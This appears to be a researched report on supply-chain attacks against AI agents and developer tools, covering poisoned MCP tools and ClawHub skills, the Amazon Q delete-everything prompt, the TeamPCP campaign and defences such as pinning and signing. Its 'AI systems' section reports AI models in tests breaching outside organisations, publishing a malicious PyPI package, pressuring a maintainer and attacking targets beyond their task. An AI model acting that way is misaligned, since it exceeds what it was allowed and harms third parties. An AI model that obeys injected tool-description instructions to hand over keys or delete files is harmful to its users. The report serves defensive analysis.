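An attacker can tamper with a tool's code or with the text that the agent reads. Code hidden in a tool works the same way as code hidden in a software package. For example, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, found a skill called math-calculator whose script gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer.

Hidden instructions work because the model receives a tool's description as text, just as it receives the user's request, and may obey both. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material a model will read. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated it in April 2025 with the tool description mentioned earlier, which asked for the user's private keys. According to PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Tool*, which reproduces MITRE's case studies, the agent had to put the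 stolen credentials into one of the tool's inputs, so calling the tool sent them to the attacker's remote MCP server.

MITRE added AI Agent Tool to its catalogue on 30 March 2026. The entry's explanation is that such tools attract attackers because a compromised agent can give them access through its *other* tools. For example, a poisoned order-lookup tool could make the retailer's assistant misuse an email tool that nobody had tampered with. MITRE also notes that thousands of MCP servers are publicly available, often without safeguards.

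### The email tool that copied in its author

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email, and its developers publish an MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025 an independent developer copied that code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The first 15 versions worked properly, according to Koi Security, which discovered the attack. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, had one extra line of code that blind-copied the developer on every email sent through the server.

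Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, and the developer deleted the package from npm. The deletion did not remove copies that people had already installed.

The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, according to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, and Paubox reports a total of 1,643 before the package was removed. Neither figure measures how many people used the malicious version or how many emails the developer received.

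MITRE describes the attack as a rug pull and reports that the package had passed 1,000 weekly downloads before the malicious update. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, two days before the malicious version. If that is right, the developer had little time to earn trust, and users probably relied more on Postmark's name than on the 15 clean versions.

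This attack needed no hidden instructions. Koi co-founder Idan Dardikman argues in ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* that companies overlook such servers because the servers bypass the usual supplier reviews and email security filters.

### The order to delete everything in Amazon Q

The Amazon Q Developer extension adds an AI coding agent to the editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025 an attacker got malicious code into an official release, version 1.84.0. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the attack to a GitHub token in the extension's build settings that had too many permissions. The attacker used the token to add the code to the public repository, and the release pipeline automatically included it in the release.

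The added code ran when the extension started and was designed to call the user's own Amazon Q command-line agent, according to Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*. It would have given the agent a written instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) lists stored data, running servers and user accounts among the targets.

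A syntax error stopped the code from working, and AWS found that the code had changed nothing in customers' systems. The company replaced the token, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version. Johnivan (2025), in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, reports that the attacker wanted to warn users about weak security. A deliberate error would fit that claim, but the error could equally have been a mistake. Johnivan also mentions speculation that a working version might have put a million developers at risk. That figure is a guess at the extension's total users, not the number who installed the bad release.

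MITRE files this case under AI Software because the attacker altered the agent's own program rather than a tool that it calls.

### Poisoned skills for OpenClaw

OpenClaw, previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers. Its users share skills through a marketplace called ClawHub.

The first well-known attack on ClawHub was a demonstration, which MITRE dates to 26 January 2026. A security researcher published a skill whose text made the agent run a command that contacted the researcher's server. PromptRiskDB reports that 16 users downloaded and ran it in the first eight hours. The researcher used the access only to warn them.

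Criminals were using the marketplace by February. Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Of these, 335 used the same trick. A skill offered something useful, such as summaries of YouTube videos, but its instructions said to install another program first. That program was Atomic Stealer, which steals credentials from Apple computers. Koi raised its count to 824 as the marketplace grew, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026).

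*MalSkillBench* (2026) found the same pattern on ClawHub, where 607 of 703 malicious skills (86.3 per cent) relied on a fake prerequisite. It attributed most of them to a few large campaigns and described them as ordinary supply-chain attacks in a new setting. A few were more specific to agents, including two that rewrote the agent's description of its own identity. All these figures count skills, so they don't show how many people installed the malware.

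### Why the published counts differ

Estimates of how many skills are malicious range from 0.16 per cent to nearly half. The highest comes from ClawHub's own security scans, which *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares with those of other marketplaces.

| Source | Skills examined | Who or what judged them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | All 2,857 on ClawHub, early 2026 | A researcher working with an AI agent | 11.9% malicious |
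| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from two other marketplaces, January 2026 | Researchers, after running the suspicious ones | 0.16% malicious |
| ClawHub's scans, in Holzbauer and colleagues | Skills on ClawHub, March 2026 | Automated scanners | 46.8% flagged |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub, May 2026 | A language model that weighed scanner results and other evidence | 0.3% malicious, 37.8% suspicious |
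| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 from ClawHub and another marketplace, July and August 2026 | Language models, from the files and a test run | 3.3% malicious, 2.1% suspicious |

Liu and colleagues used the strictest definition, counting a skill only if it did something harmful when they ran it and two researchers agreed that the harm was intentional. A search for suspicious patterns first narrowed the 98,380 skills to 4,287, of which 157 met this standard. They then rechecked 413 of the 4,130 rejected candidates and found that 1.9 per cent were attacks they had missed. The same rate across all 4,130 would add about 78 skills and raise the total to 0.24 per cent of all skills. Even that may be too low, because most of the 413 contained triggers that had not gone off during the 60-second test.

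The very high figures mostly count skills flagged as suspicious, which are not necessarily malicious. On ClawHub, "suspicious" means that someone should review the skill before trusting it, perhaps because it has broad access or doesn't explain what it does. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged and compared each skill with the GitHub project it came from. Only 15 (0.52 per cent) still looked suspicious. That percentage is of flagged cases, not all skills, and the sample excluded ClawHub, where the largest known campaign took place. The comparison could also miss a malicious skill if an attacker built a convincing project around it.

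Pandey and colleagues' figures also have limitations. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were hacking tools published as skills, which may not be meant to harm the person who installs them. The team had not finished checking the flagged skills by hand, and most of the researchers work for the company that makes the scanner.

The share of ClawHub skills found to be malicious fell from 11.9 to 0.3 per cent between two studies. The studies used different methods, the marketplace grew about 24-fold between them, and it removes skills it judges malicious, so the fall doesn't show that attackers lost interest. The strictest evidence suggests that well below 1 per cent of skills are malicious outside large campaigns, with a wide margin of error.

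Harmless skills can still be vulnerable. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that an outsider could have taken over, because two marketplaces linked to GitHub projects under abandoned account names that anyone could register. Users had downloaded the most popular of these skills 2,032 times.

MCP servers are harder to count because no central register lists them. *Exposed by Design* (2026) combined 11 kinds of source to find 640 working servers on the internet, and warns that estimates based on selected samples or code repositories are biased. Earlier experiments, summarised in *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), found that malicious servers are cheap to make and that users struggle to recognise them. The experiments don't show how common such servers are.

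### Why package scanners miss written instructions

Scanners designed for packages look for known malware and dangerous operations in code. But Liu and colleagues found 532 of the 632 problems in the malicious skills they studied (84.2 per cent) in SKILL.md files, and only 8.5 per cent in scripts. They classed only 209 of the 632 as attempts to manipulate the agent, so at least 323 of the problems in SKILL.md files were of other kinds, such as steps for downloading and running a program. A scanner that examined only code files would miss both the manipulation attempts and the other problems in SKILL.md files.

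A skill may contain only a request to install a fake prerequisite from another website, which keeps the malware out of the skill itself. Users can't scan the code of a remote MCP server, and its operator can change a tool's code or description after they have approved it.

Written instructions are also hard to judge out of context. An instruction like "Send the notes to this address" could be a skill's legitimate purpose or a way to steal the notes. Koc and colleagues describe a harmless skill that copied meeting notes using the user's existing login. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, a scanner that examines a skill's instructions, gave it a risk score of 100, while the average for skills with a clean verdict was 22.1.

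Koc and colleagues, who work for NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation, compared SkillSpector with VirusTotal, which combines the results of about 70 antivirus programs, and with a third scanner that searches for risky patterns in code and text.

| Scanner | Flagged among 206 "malicious" skills | Flagged among 25,504 "suspicious" skills |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 72.8% | 12.7% |
| Pattern search | 12.6% | 12.0% |
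| SkillSpector | 6.8% | 75.3% |

All three scanners flagged the same skill in only 0.69 per cent of cases. These percentages show that antivirus programs and text analysis pick out different skills, but they don't measure accuracy, because ClawHub's final verdict already took the scanners' results into account. *SkillScreen* (2026), a detector that reads a skill's text and refers suspicious ones to a person, can miss behaviour that exists only in the accompanying code, which is the opposite weakness to a package scanner's. Its developers recommend separate checks for such behaviour.

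### What limiting an agent's permissions changes

Limiting permissions reduces what a malicious tool can do, though it doesn't make the tool easier to detect. Unit 42 warns that OpenClaw does not isolate skills from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to. Pandey and colleagues found that 397 of the 6,309 skills they studied (6.3 per cent) appeared able both to read credentials and to send data over the network. A user who blocks either ability for the agent's whole session prevents skills from stealing credentials this way, whatever their instructions are.

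The skill format has a field where the author lists tools that the agent may use without asking the user. The field looks like a permission list but doesn't restrict anything, and in at least one major agent all the other tools remain available. Only 770 of 6,061 skills used the field, and in 59 per cent of those the list omitted something the skill could do.

Asking the user to confirm actions helps only if the agent asks about the dangerous ones. In October 2025, AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that Amazon Q could run some commands without confirmation, including ones normally used to search files. An attacker could exploit this by hiding instructions in a file.

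Tighter permissions would have helped to different degrees in the three cases. With read-only access, Amazon Q could not have deleted cloud resources, even if the attacker's code had worked. Restricting OpenClaw could have stopped the agent from installing a fake prerequisite, but not a user from installing it by hand. The postmark-mcp server needed permission to send email, and that was enough to send the extra copy. A narrower token could have blocked its access to other data, but only a limit on who could receive the emails would have stopped the theft.

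## Who carries out these compromises, and what harm follows?

Many of the attacks described so far, including the hijacking of agent-framework, have no publicly identified culprit. The main exception is TeamPCP, the criminal group that investigators blame for the March attack on LiteLLM. It boasted about its attacks, and police have arrested two alleged members.

### TeamPCP

TeamPCP began by breaking into exposed servers. According to Sophos' *Vect and TeamPCP partner for ransomware campaigns*, the group became notorious in December 2025, when it exploited a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. It also attacked poorly secured installations of Docker, Kubernetes and Ray, a program that spreads AI workloads across many machines. Oligo Security's *New intelligence links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0* traces the group's activity to 2020 and attributes a 2025 campaign to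 it.

In March 2026 the group began targeting developer tools. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), an alert issued on 2 July, lists Trivy, LiteLLM, the code scanner KICS and a Python package from the telecoms company Telnyx among the tools the group altered.

Several kinds of evidence connect these attacks to the group. The threat-intelligence company SOCRadar found the words "TeamPCP Cloud stealer" inside the malware in every phase of the campaign, and the group listed its other names on its Telegram channel. Neither is conclusive, since anyone can copy text and criminals sometimes take credit for other people's work. Oligo linked the attacks to the group through shared servers and what the intruders did after they got in, which are harder to fake.

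News reports often blame TeamPCP, probably wrongly, for Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that compromised more than 180 npm packages in September 2025. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, says in Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) that there is no sign that TeamPCP carried out the original attack, although the group later copied the worm. The FBI calls the copy Mini Shai-Hulud.

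Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, in Western Australia on 26 August 2026 and charged them with a total of 14 offences. US prosecutors then announced an indictment of the younger man, Ruben Thomson, for conspiracy to commit computer fraud and for obtaining information from a protected computer (Vicens, 2026, *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking*). An FBI official called him the group's alleged leader (Information Age, *Australian youths charged over cybercrime syndicate*). No court had tested these allegations when the men were charged.

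Private researchers had found the same name by following reused accounts. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) mentions leaked passwords and a gaming profile about ten years old. The news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) also found an account in Thomson's name on HackerOne, where researchers report software flaws for rewards. Security companies had already linked its username to TeamPCP. Internet addresses alone would have been misleading, because Google had traced the main operator's connections to South Africa.

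Thomson's part in the LiteLLM attack is less clear. In July the man whom KrebsOnSecurity identifies as Thomson told the site that he had stopped committing crimes for TeamPCP in March, just before that attack. He also said that at least one other person had taken over. His account is self-serving. SOCRadar found messages in which members discussed a change of leadership, but the messages date from 25 March, the day after the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared.

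TeamPCP also has no fixed membership. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, calls it a "peer community of individually skilled actors". In May, after the source code of the worm's latest version appeared online, the group offered $1,000 in the cryptocurrency Monero to whoever used it for the largest supply-chain attack. It scored contestants by the download counts of the packages they compromised, and said it would buy any useful access they gained. Finding the worm's code in a package is therefore no longer good evidence that TeamPCP put it there.

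Attacks on LiteLLM also continued after the arrests, with the malicious October release coming out eight weeks later. The published investigations do not name the attacker.

Eriksen thinks the group is not especially sophisticated but is quick to use techniques that others have published. He told KrebsOnSecurity that language models have made this much easier, because an attacker no longer needs to fully understand a technique to adapt it. This is an experienced observer's impression, not a measurement, but if he is right, it would help explain how a group that left so many traces could do so much damage.

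### The North Korean group

In August 2026 Amazon blamed a North Korean group for a surge in attacks on open-source packages (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*). Security companies call the group Sapphire Sleet, Stardust Chollima or BlueNoroff. The US government sanctioned BlueNoroff in 2019 for stealing from banks, so money is a likely motive for these attacks too. Amazon's warning covers open-source software in general and doesn't show that the group is particularly interested in AI systems.

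Investigators often attribute attacks to a state because the attackers reuse servers or domains from earlier operations. *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* (2026), from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, describes a compromise of packages for the programming language Rust through a dependency with a misleading name. The attack used infrastructure that overlapped with operations already blamed on North Korea. Such an overlap is a good reason for suspicion, but separate groups can rent the same servers, and any mistake in the earlier attribution carries over to the new one.

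### Researchers

Lists of supply-chain attacks often include demonstrations by researchers. The empty huggingface-cli package, PoisonGPT and the first well-known malicious skill on ClawHub all reached real users, but researchers made them to expose a weakness. Counting these as attacks is most misleading for trojaned weights, because every known example is a demonstration.

What a payload takes or destroys, and whether its author promptly told the victims, are better evidence for separating the two than the uploader's stated intentions, which proved unreliable in the torchtriton and Amazon Q cases.

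### AI systems

AI systems have also carried out supply-chain attacks during tests. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI that ran on 15 real systems.

In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressed the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept code, and that the maintainer had refused. An attacker who persuades a maintainer doesn't need a stolen token, because the maintainer publishes the code.

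The institute's September results concern a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web, the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, against targets outside the scope of its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. The tests ran in a simulation, and the testers had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous hacking activity. The result therefore shows what the model tends to do without those filters, not how often the product customers use would do it. The simulation kept the attack away from real systems, but Anthropic's misconfigured tests show that such separation can fail.

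Responsibility was easy to establish in Anthropic's case because the company ran the models and reported the incident itself. A criminal using an agent would not report it, and the agent's traces might look much like a person's work.

### The archive of stolen data

The best measure of the harm from any of these attacks is an archive of data that TeamPCP stole in March 2026. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes it as a 153 GB compressed file containing 433,909 files. Many are runner dumps, which record a build server's settings and secrets during a job. Hudson Rock, which sells information about stolen credentials, linked 118,829 dumps to 2,488 company domains.

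CloudSEK (2026), a competitor, announced in August that the theft might have affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. The pipeline figure is almost certainly the number of files in the archive, rounded up. A pipeline can leave a new file each time it runs, and the dumps Hudson Rock could identify average 48 per domain, so there may be far fewer separate pipelines.

Other organisations have published their own totals. CybelAngel's *The LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes the company's review of the same archive, and Corgea (2026) quotes a count by StepSecurity.

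| Source | What it counted | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Hudson Rock | Company domains identified in the archive | 2,488 |
| CloudSEK | Organisations possibly affected | More than 2,500 |
| StepSecurity, in Corgea | Organisations with secrets stolen between 19 and 24 March | 2,186 |
| CybelAngel | Organisations linked to the archive | More than 2,000 |
| Australian police, in Help Net Security | Organisations hit by the group's campaign | More than 1,000 |

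The first four totals are similar, but they describe the same stolen data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The police figure is a minimum, and officers were still examining the seized data. Police also estimate that the group stole more than 500,000 credentials, whereas StepSecurity counted 78,330 secrets. The police estimate covers more attacks, and either count could include the same key more than once.

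Police estimate the worldwide cleanup cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. The alleged leader told KrebsOnSecurity that he had earned about $20,000 in all. That may be too low, as one of the charges against Thomson concerns criminal proceeds of at least $100,000. Even so, the victims' costs seem to have far exceeded the attackers' income.

### What a name in the archive proves

A company's name in the archive is strong evidence that TeamPCP's malware ran on a machine holding data connected with that company, but it doesn't prove that the company installed LiteLLM. According to Corgea, SOCRadar believes that many of the named organisations lost their data earlier, through the compromised Trivy scanner. The dates support this for at least some records, because StepSecurity's count starts on 19 March and the malicious LiteLLM versions did not exist until 24 March.

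The name may also belong to the wrong company. In one dump, the developer's email address was at SiriusXM, an American radio company, but the server names showed that the machine belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz. Hudson Rock therefore gives more weight to internal server names than to email addresses.

A name also doesn't prove that anyone used the stolen credentials. CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) warns that "reconstructed exposure is not the same as confirmed compromise". CybelAngel says the credentials worked when they were stolen, but some were temporary tokens that would have expired soon afterwards, and companies that reacted in March will have replaced many of the others. A long-lived cloud key that nobody has replaced could still let someone in months later.

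A company may be affected even if it can't find its name. Hudson Rock found many files that contained database passwords and cloud keys but nothing to identify their owner. It couldn't warn those organisations, and some of them may not know they lost anything.

### From one package to the next

Investigators have repeatedly seen the stolen credentials lead to attacks on more packages. A token stolen through Trivy let the attackers compromise LiteLLM. On 27 March, three days after the LiteLLM attack, two malicious versions of Telnyx's Python package appeared on PyPI. Hudson Rock found Telnyx's GitHub and Docker credentials in the stolen data, but only infers that the attackers used them.

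The campaign then grew. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026) lists 32 compromised packages from Red Hat's cloud services, 323 from the AntV project and others from the French model developer Mistral AI. In May the group claimed to have reached at least 3,800 of GitHub's code repositories after one of the company's developers installed a compromised extension. *Shai-Hulud hackers* (Cluley, 2026) names OpenAI as another victim. There is no public evidence that the group altered any company's model weights, which would have required access to different systems.

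### Stolen model keys

CybelAngel found keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Gemini and several smaller model providers in the March archive. Whoever holds such a key can sell it or run models at its owner's expense, a practice called LLMjacking.

The October attack gives the clearest evidence of what attackers do with these credentials. Help Net Security reported that Wiz saw the attacker begin testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials about four and a half hours after the credentials left the victims' systems. The attacker checked whether each one gave access to the models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. In a few cases, the attacker then listed the victim's user accounts and access keys.

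Wiz observed the theft and the testing, but these reports don't describe the attacker running models on a victim's account. Evidence of resale is also indirect. TeamPCP announced that it would buy access from other criminals, and ramimac describes it as a broker of such access, but neither proves that it sold model keys.

### Extortion and confirmed victims

Infosecurity Magazine (2026) quotes Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, predicting more break-ins and extortion attempts within weeks of the LiteLLM attack. By July the FBI had confirmed that TeamPCP was extorting victims and publishing their names on a leak site, where criminals threaten to release stolen data. The US indictment also alleges that Thomson and others obtained ransom payments in return for promises not to leak data.

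TeamPCP also worked with Vect, a ransomware group. Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* reconstructs how the attackers probably got into six of the campaign's victims. The quality of the evidence varies considerably.

| Victim | Best evidence of a breach | What is less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Telnyx | The company confirmed that its Python package was malicious but said its own platform and customer data were safe | Which stolen credential the attackers used |
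| European Commission | CERT-EU confirmed a breach of its cloud systems | How far the attackers got with the stolen keys |
| Mercor | The company confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it | How much data the attackers took, and who has it |
| Cisco | News reports of stolen source code | Which stolen credentials gave access to the code |
| S&P Global | Credentials in the archive and a listing on Vect's site | Vect's claim to have taken 250 GB |
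| Guesty | Credentials in the archive and a listing on Vect's site | Vect's claim to have taken 700 GB, including four million emails |

The first three have the best support because the victim or an official body confirmed the incident. CERT-EU did so within about two weeks of the Trivy attack, according to headlines in a series of updates by Hartman (2026) for the Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet attacks. Vect's claims about the size of the thefts are much less reliable, since an extortionist gains by exaggerating a theft.

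The name "the LiteLLM attack" is too narrow for the whole campaign. Cisco's data came from a build server running the compromised Trivy step, so an organisation that had never used LiteLLM could still have lost its credentials to the same group.

### What happened at Mercor

Mercor pays specialists to write and assess training material for AI companies, so a breach there could expose how several developers train their models. If the reports about what the attackers took are accurate, that exposure would make this the most important case for AI developers.

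Mercor confirmed a link to LiteLLM. The stolen data supports this, because Hudson Rock found in it Mercor's keys for Anthropic's models and for the software Mercor uses to manage projects and data. The attackers may have been able to use those keys to move further into Mercor's systems, but the keys don't show which files the attackers copied.

The larger claims come from Hudson Rock, which cites "available reports" that the attackers took about four terabytes of data, including 939 GB of source code, video interviews, and the Social Security numbers and biometric data of more than 40,000 contractors. The reports describe the loss of training methods only as a possibility. Meta paused a large data contract with Mercor after the breach, which suggests that it took the risk seriously but isn't evidence of what was in the stolen files. Contractors and others could learn more from several class-action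 lawsuits.

The extortion group Lapsus$ says it has sold all of Mercor's data to Chinese companies. Hudson Rock repeats the claim without confirming it. The group may want to frighten other victims into paying, so its claim shouldn't count as an observed sale.

### Wrong answers to the public

A tampered model could also give the public wrong or dangerous answers. No published account of TeamPCP's campaign describes this, and the closest real incidents are still the false ransomware samples and the abuse of the chatbot Tay.

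Criminals have opportunities to alter training data, for example through a stolen Hugging Face token or a break-in at a data supplier. But they can use a stolen key within hours and threaten to publish stolen files the same day. To profit from altered training data, they would have to wait for a customer to train a model on it and hope the change survived.

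## What do the available defences prevent, and what do they miss?

Most of the known harm began with malicious code that stole credentials, and several inexpensive controls would have blocked or reduced it. An organisation can apply these controls when it chooses a component, obtains it, allows it into its systems, runs it, and responds if it turns out to be compromised. They do much less against harmful behaviour that a model has learned.

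### Choosing a component and a supplier

A package can't harm an organisation that never installs it. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package. LiteLLM told its users that they didn't need to do anything, because its software contacts Mistral's service directly instead of installing that package. But LiteLLM's engineers have to write and maintain the code for that connection themselves, and replacing a library as large as PyTorch in this way would be impractical.

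A buyer who does need a component can often choose a safer form of it, such as a model in safetensors instead of pickle. Joint guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of eight countries, including Australia, the UK and the US, covers this choice and the questions to put to suppliers. It first appeared in October 2025 and asks organisations to:

- identify their AI suppliers and those suppliers' subcontractors, and assess how each one protects its systems and data
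- agree in contracts who is responsible for which part of security, and make sure suppliers report flaws and incidents
- obtain and maintain an inventory of the system's components
- keep outside data on an isolated system until they have tested it
- use model formats that can't run code
- check hashes and signatures, and keep a register of the model versions they have approved
- plan in advance how they would respond to an incident

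The guidance leaves each organisation to decide which measures matter most. Its advice on contracts suits a company that pays its suppliers, but LiteLLM, agent-framework and PyTorch are free to download, and most of their users have no contract that would let them audit anyone. The guidance also says that safer ways of loading models rarely have significant drawbacks. That is a little optimistic, since PyTorch's restricted loading rejected more than a third of the harmless models in the PickleBall test.

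### Pinning by version and by hash

Pinning a package by version makes the installer fetch only that version, such as LiteLLM 1.82.6. This would have kept out all three malicious LiteLLM releases, because each had a new version number. But up to half of LiteLLM installations in March were unpinned.

Pinning by hash is stricter, because it also fixes the contents of the downloaded file. Developers usually keep these hashes in a lock file, which lists every package the program needs, including indirect dependencies. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` doesn't produce a lock file, since it records only names and version numbers.

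The difference between a version pin and a hash pin matters because a PyPI release is a set of files for different operating systems and Python versions. Before July 2026, when PyPI set its 14-day limit on adding files, an attacker could have added one to an old release, and the installer might have chosen it as the best match for the user's computer. A version pin would have allowed that file, but a hash pin would have rejected it.

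PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains that some projects had relied on adding files to existing releases to support new versions of Python. But of the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. In the forum discussion *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, maintainers complained that the rule broke the way they rehearsed releases on PyPI's test site.

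PyPI tells users not to rely on the rule yet, because they have no official way to check whether a release is closed. The rule also doesn't stop an attacker from publishing a new version, which happened in every PyPI hijacking described here.

The same principle applies to other components. When the attackers moved trivy-action's tags, a project that identified the step by the hash of its source code instead of by a tag would have been safe. Users can also pin a Hugging Face model to one saved state of its repository, which fixes the weights and the Python code and chat template stored with them.

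Pinning keeps out later changes, but doesn't help if the component was already malicious when the developer pinned it. Pinning also keeps old flaws in place until somebody updates the pin, and each update means deciding again whether to trust a new release.

### Waiting before adopting a release

Developers can set an installer to ignore any package uploaded within the last few days, which gives other people time to find a malicious release and have it removed. The installer uv already supported such a delay in March 2026, and pip added an easy way to set one in version 26.1. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to developers, now waits three days by default, SecurityWeek reports.

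In the October attack on LiteLLM, for example, PyPI offered version 1.107.0 for 104 minutes, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on the 21st. An installer with a one-day delay would have skipped that version and installed an older, clean one.

Longer waits would have helped less in some earlier cases.

| Malicious release | Time available | Would a three-day wait have kept it out? |
|---|---|---|
| agent-framework, November 2026 | 31 minutes, then about 8 minutes | Yes |
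| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Up to about five days | Only for the first three days |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | About eight days | Only for the first three days |

The table makes waiting look somewhat better than it is, because it can include only attacks that somebody discovered. A malicious release that went unnoticed for a year would not be in it. The delay also has to be set wherever packages are installed, and it doesn't cover container images such as LiteLLM's.

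#### Does somebody else have to go first?

One objection to waiting is that it works only if other people don't wait. The March attack on LiteLLM supports this. Callum McMahon noticed it because the malware crashed his machine, and PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users. If everyone had waited three days, no user's machine would have crashed in that time. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, suggests that without the bug that caused the crash, the malware could have gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

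In October, several security companies spotted the malicious LiteLLM release within six minutes of its publication, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*. They didn't need a customer to install it first, because such companies scan new packages as they appear. PyPI then took about 98 minutes to quarantine the release. Reports from trusted researchers can trigger an automatic quarantine on PyPI, as they did for Telnyx, but that quarantine still came 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report.

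The objection is therefore strongest for malware that looks harmless to a scanner. The email-copying line in postmark-mcp was an ordinary instruction to an email program, and it went unreported for about eight days. An attacker who expects users to wait three days can also delay a payload for a week. That would hide it from people who watch what a package does, though not necessarily from those who read its code.

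#### What about urgent fixes?

A delay can also leave a known flaw unpatched for longer. PyPI therefore recommends combining the delay with a scanner for known flaws, so that security updates can skip the wait. Dependabot and Renovate, another update tool, both exempt security updates by default.

The exception has become more important because attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. LiteLLM (2026) argues that AI agents have made this much faster, and it plans to release fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry before making them public. Anyone without access to that registry would wait longer for the fix, even if they had set no delay. LiteLLM has a commercial interest in this plan because it already offers a private registry to enterprise customers.

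Waiting about three days before installing routine updates, but not published security fixes, seems a reasonable compromise. The short attacks in the table have the clearest record of reaching many users, and routine updates are rarely urgent.

### Checking how a release was made

Before admitting a release, an organisation can check where it came from. Some of this depends on the supplier.

Trusted Publishing, which LiteLLM adopted after March, leaves no permanent PyPI token to steal. It does not stop an attacker who uses the official pipeline, as the October attacker did, so the Mozilla.ai guide's claim that it "eliminates the attack vector entirely" is fair only if the vector is a stolen PyPI token. Trusted Publishing is still worth having because it forces an attacker to get into the pipeline.

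PyPI also recommends that projects don't let outsiders' proposals start sensitive automated steps, which addresses the weakness that let an attacker into Ultralytics. It further recommends that a person approve each release. This protection fails if an attacker controls the reviewers' accounts, and the October attacker had tokens for both people whose approval LiteLLM needed.

A build attestation is a signed build record that users can check, like those LiteLLM added after March. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used framework for judging build records. Level 1 requires a record to exist, and level 2 requires the build service to sign it. Level 3 also requires safeguards that prevent one build from interfering with another or reaching the signing key.

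Many projects create the signatures with Sigstore, a free service. The developer's software makes a new pair of keys for each release. Sigstore checks the developer's identity through an account with a company such as Google or Microsoft, then issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity and is typically valid for about ten minutes. The software signs the release with the private key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log from which nobody can remove entries unnoticed. The developer never needs the private key again, so there is no permanent signing key for an attacker to steal.

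A user who receives such a release can check whether the signature is valid, whether the expected pipeline built the release, and whether the record names the expected source code. LiteLLM's malicious Docker image in October would have passed the first two checks. Software that compared the repository's name with an approved list would have rejected the image at the third check, without relying on a person to notice the extra hyphen in the name.

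The attacker had an owner's token and could have defeated that check by putting the malicious code in LiteLLM's real repository, though more people might have seen it there. The attestation would then have correctly named the source of a malicious release. Attestations show how a release was made, but users still have to judge whether the source code is safe.

### The case for signing models

Developers can sign models in much the same way, using a free library that computes a hash of the model's files and signs the result. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released the library's first stable version in April 2025, working with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, according to Slashdot's *Open Source Coalition Announces 'Model-Signing' with Sigstore*.

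*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* makes the fullest argument for doing this. In it, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) present the library as their own work. They point out that, at present, someone who breaks into a developer's account or works for the model hub can replace a model without changing its name. Researchers had already found 1,681 accidentally exposed Hugging Face tokens, and some accounts have access to hundreds of models.

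One proposed remedy is a public log of model signatures, modelled on the logs used in web security. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. Browser makers and others responded by recording certificates in public logs, where a website's owner can look for any that they didn't request. A log of model signatures wouldn't prevent a bad signature, but it would let developers find signatures they didn't authorise and let users confirm that they have received the same model as everyone else.

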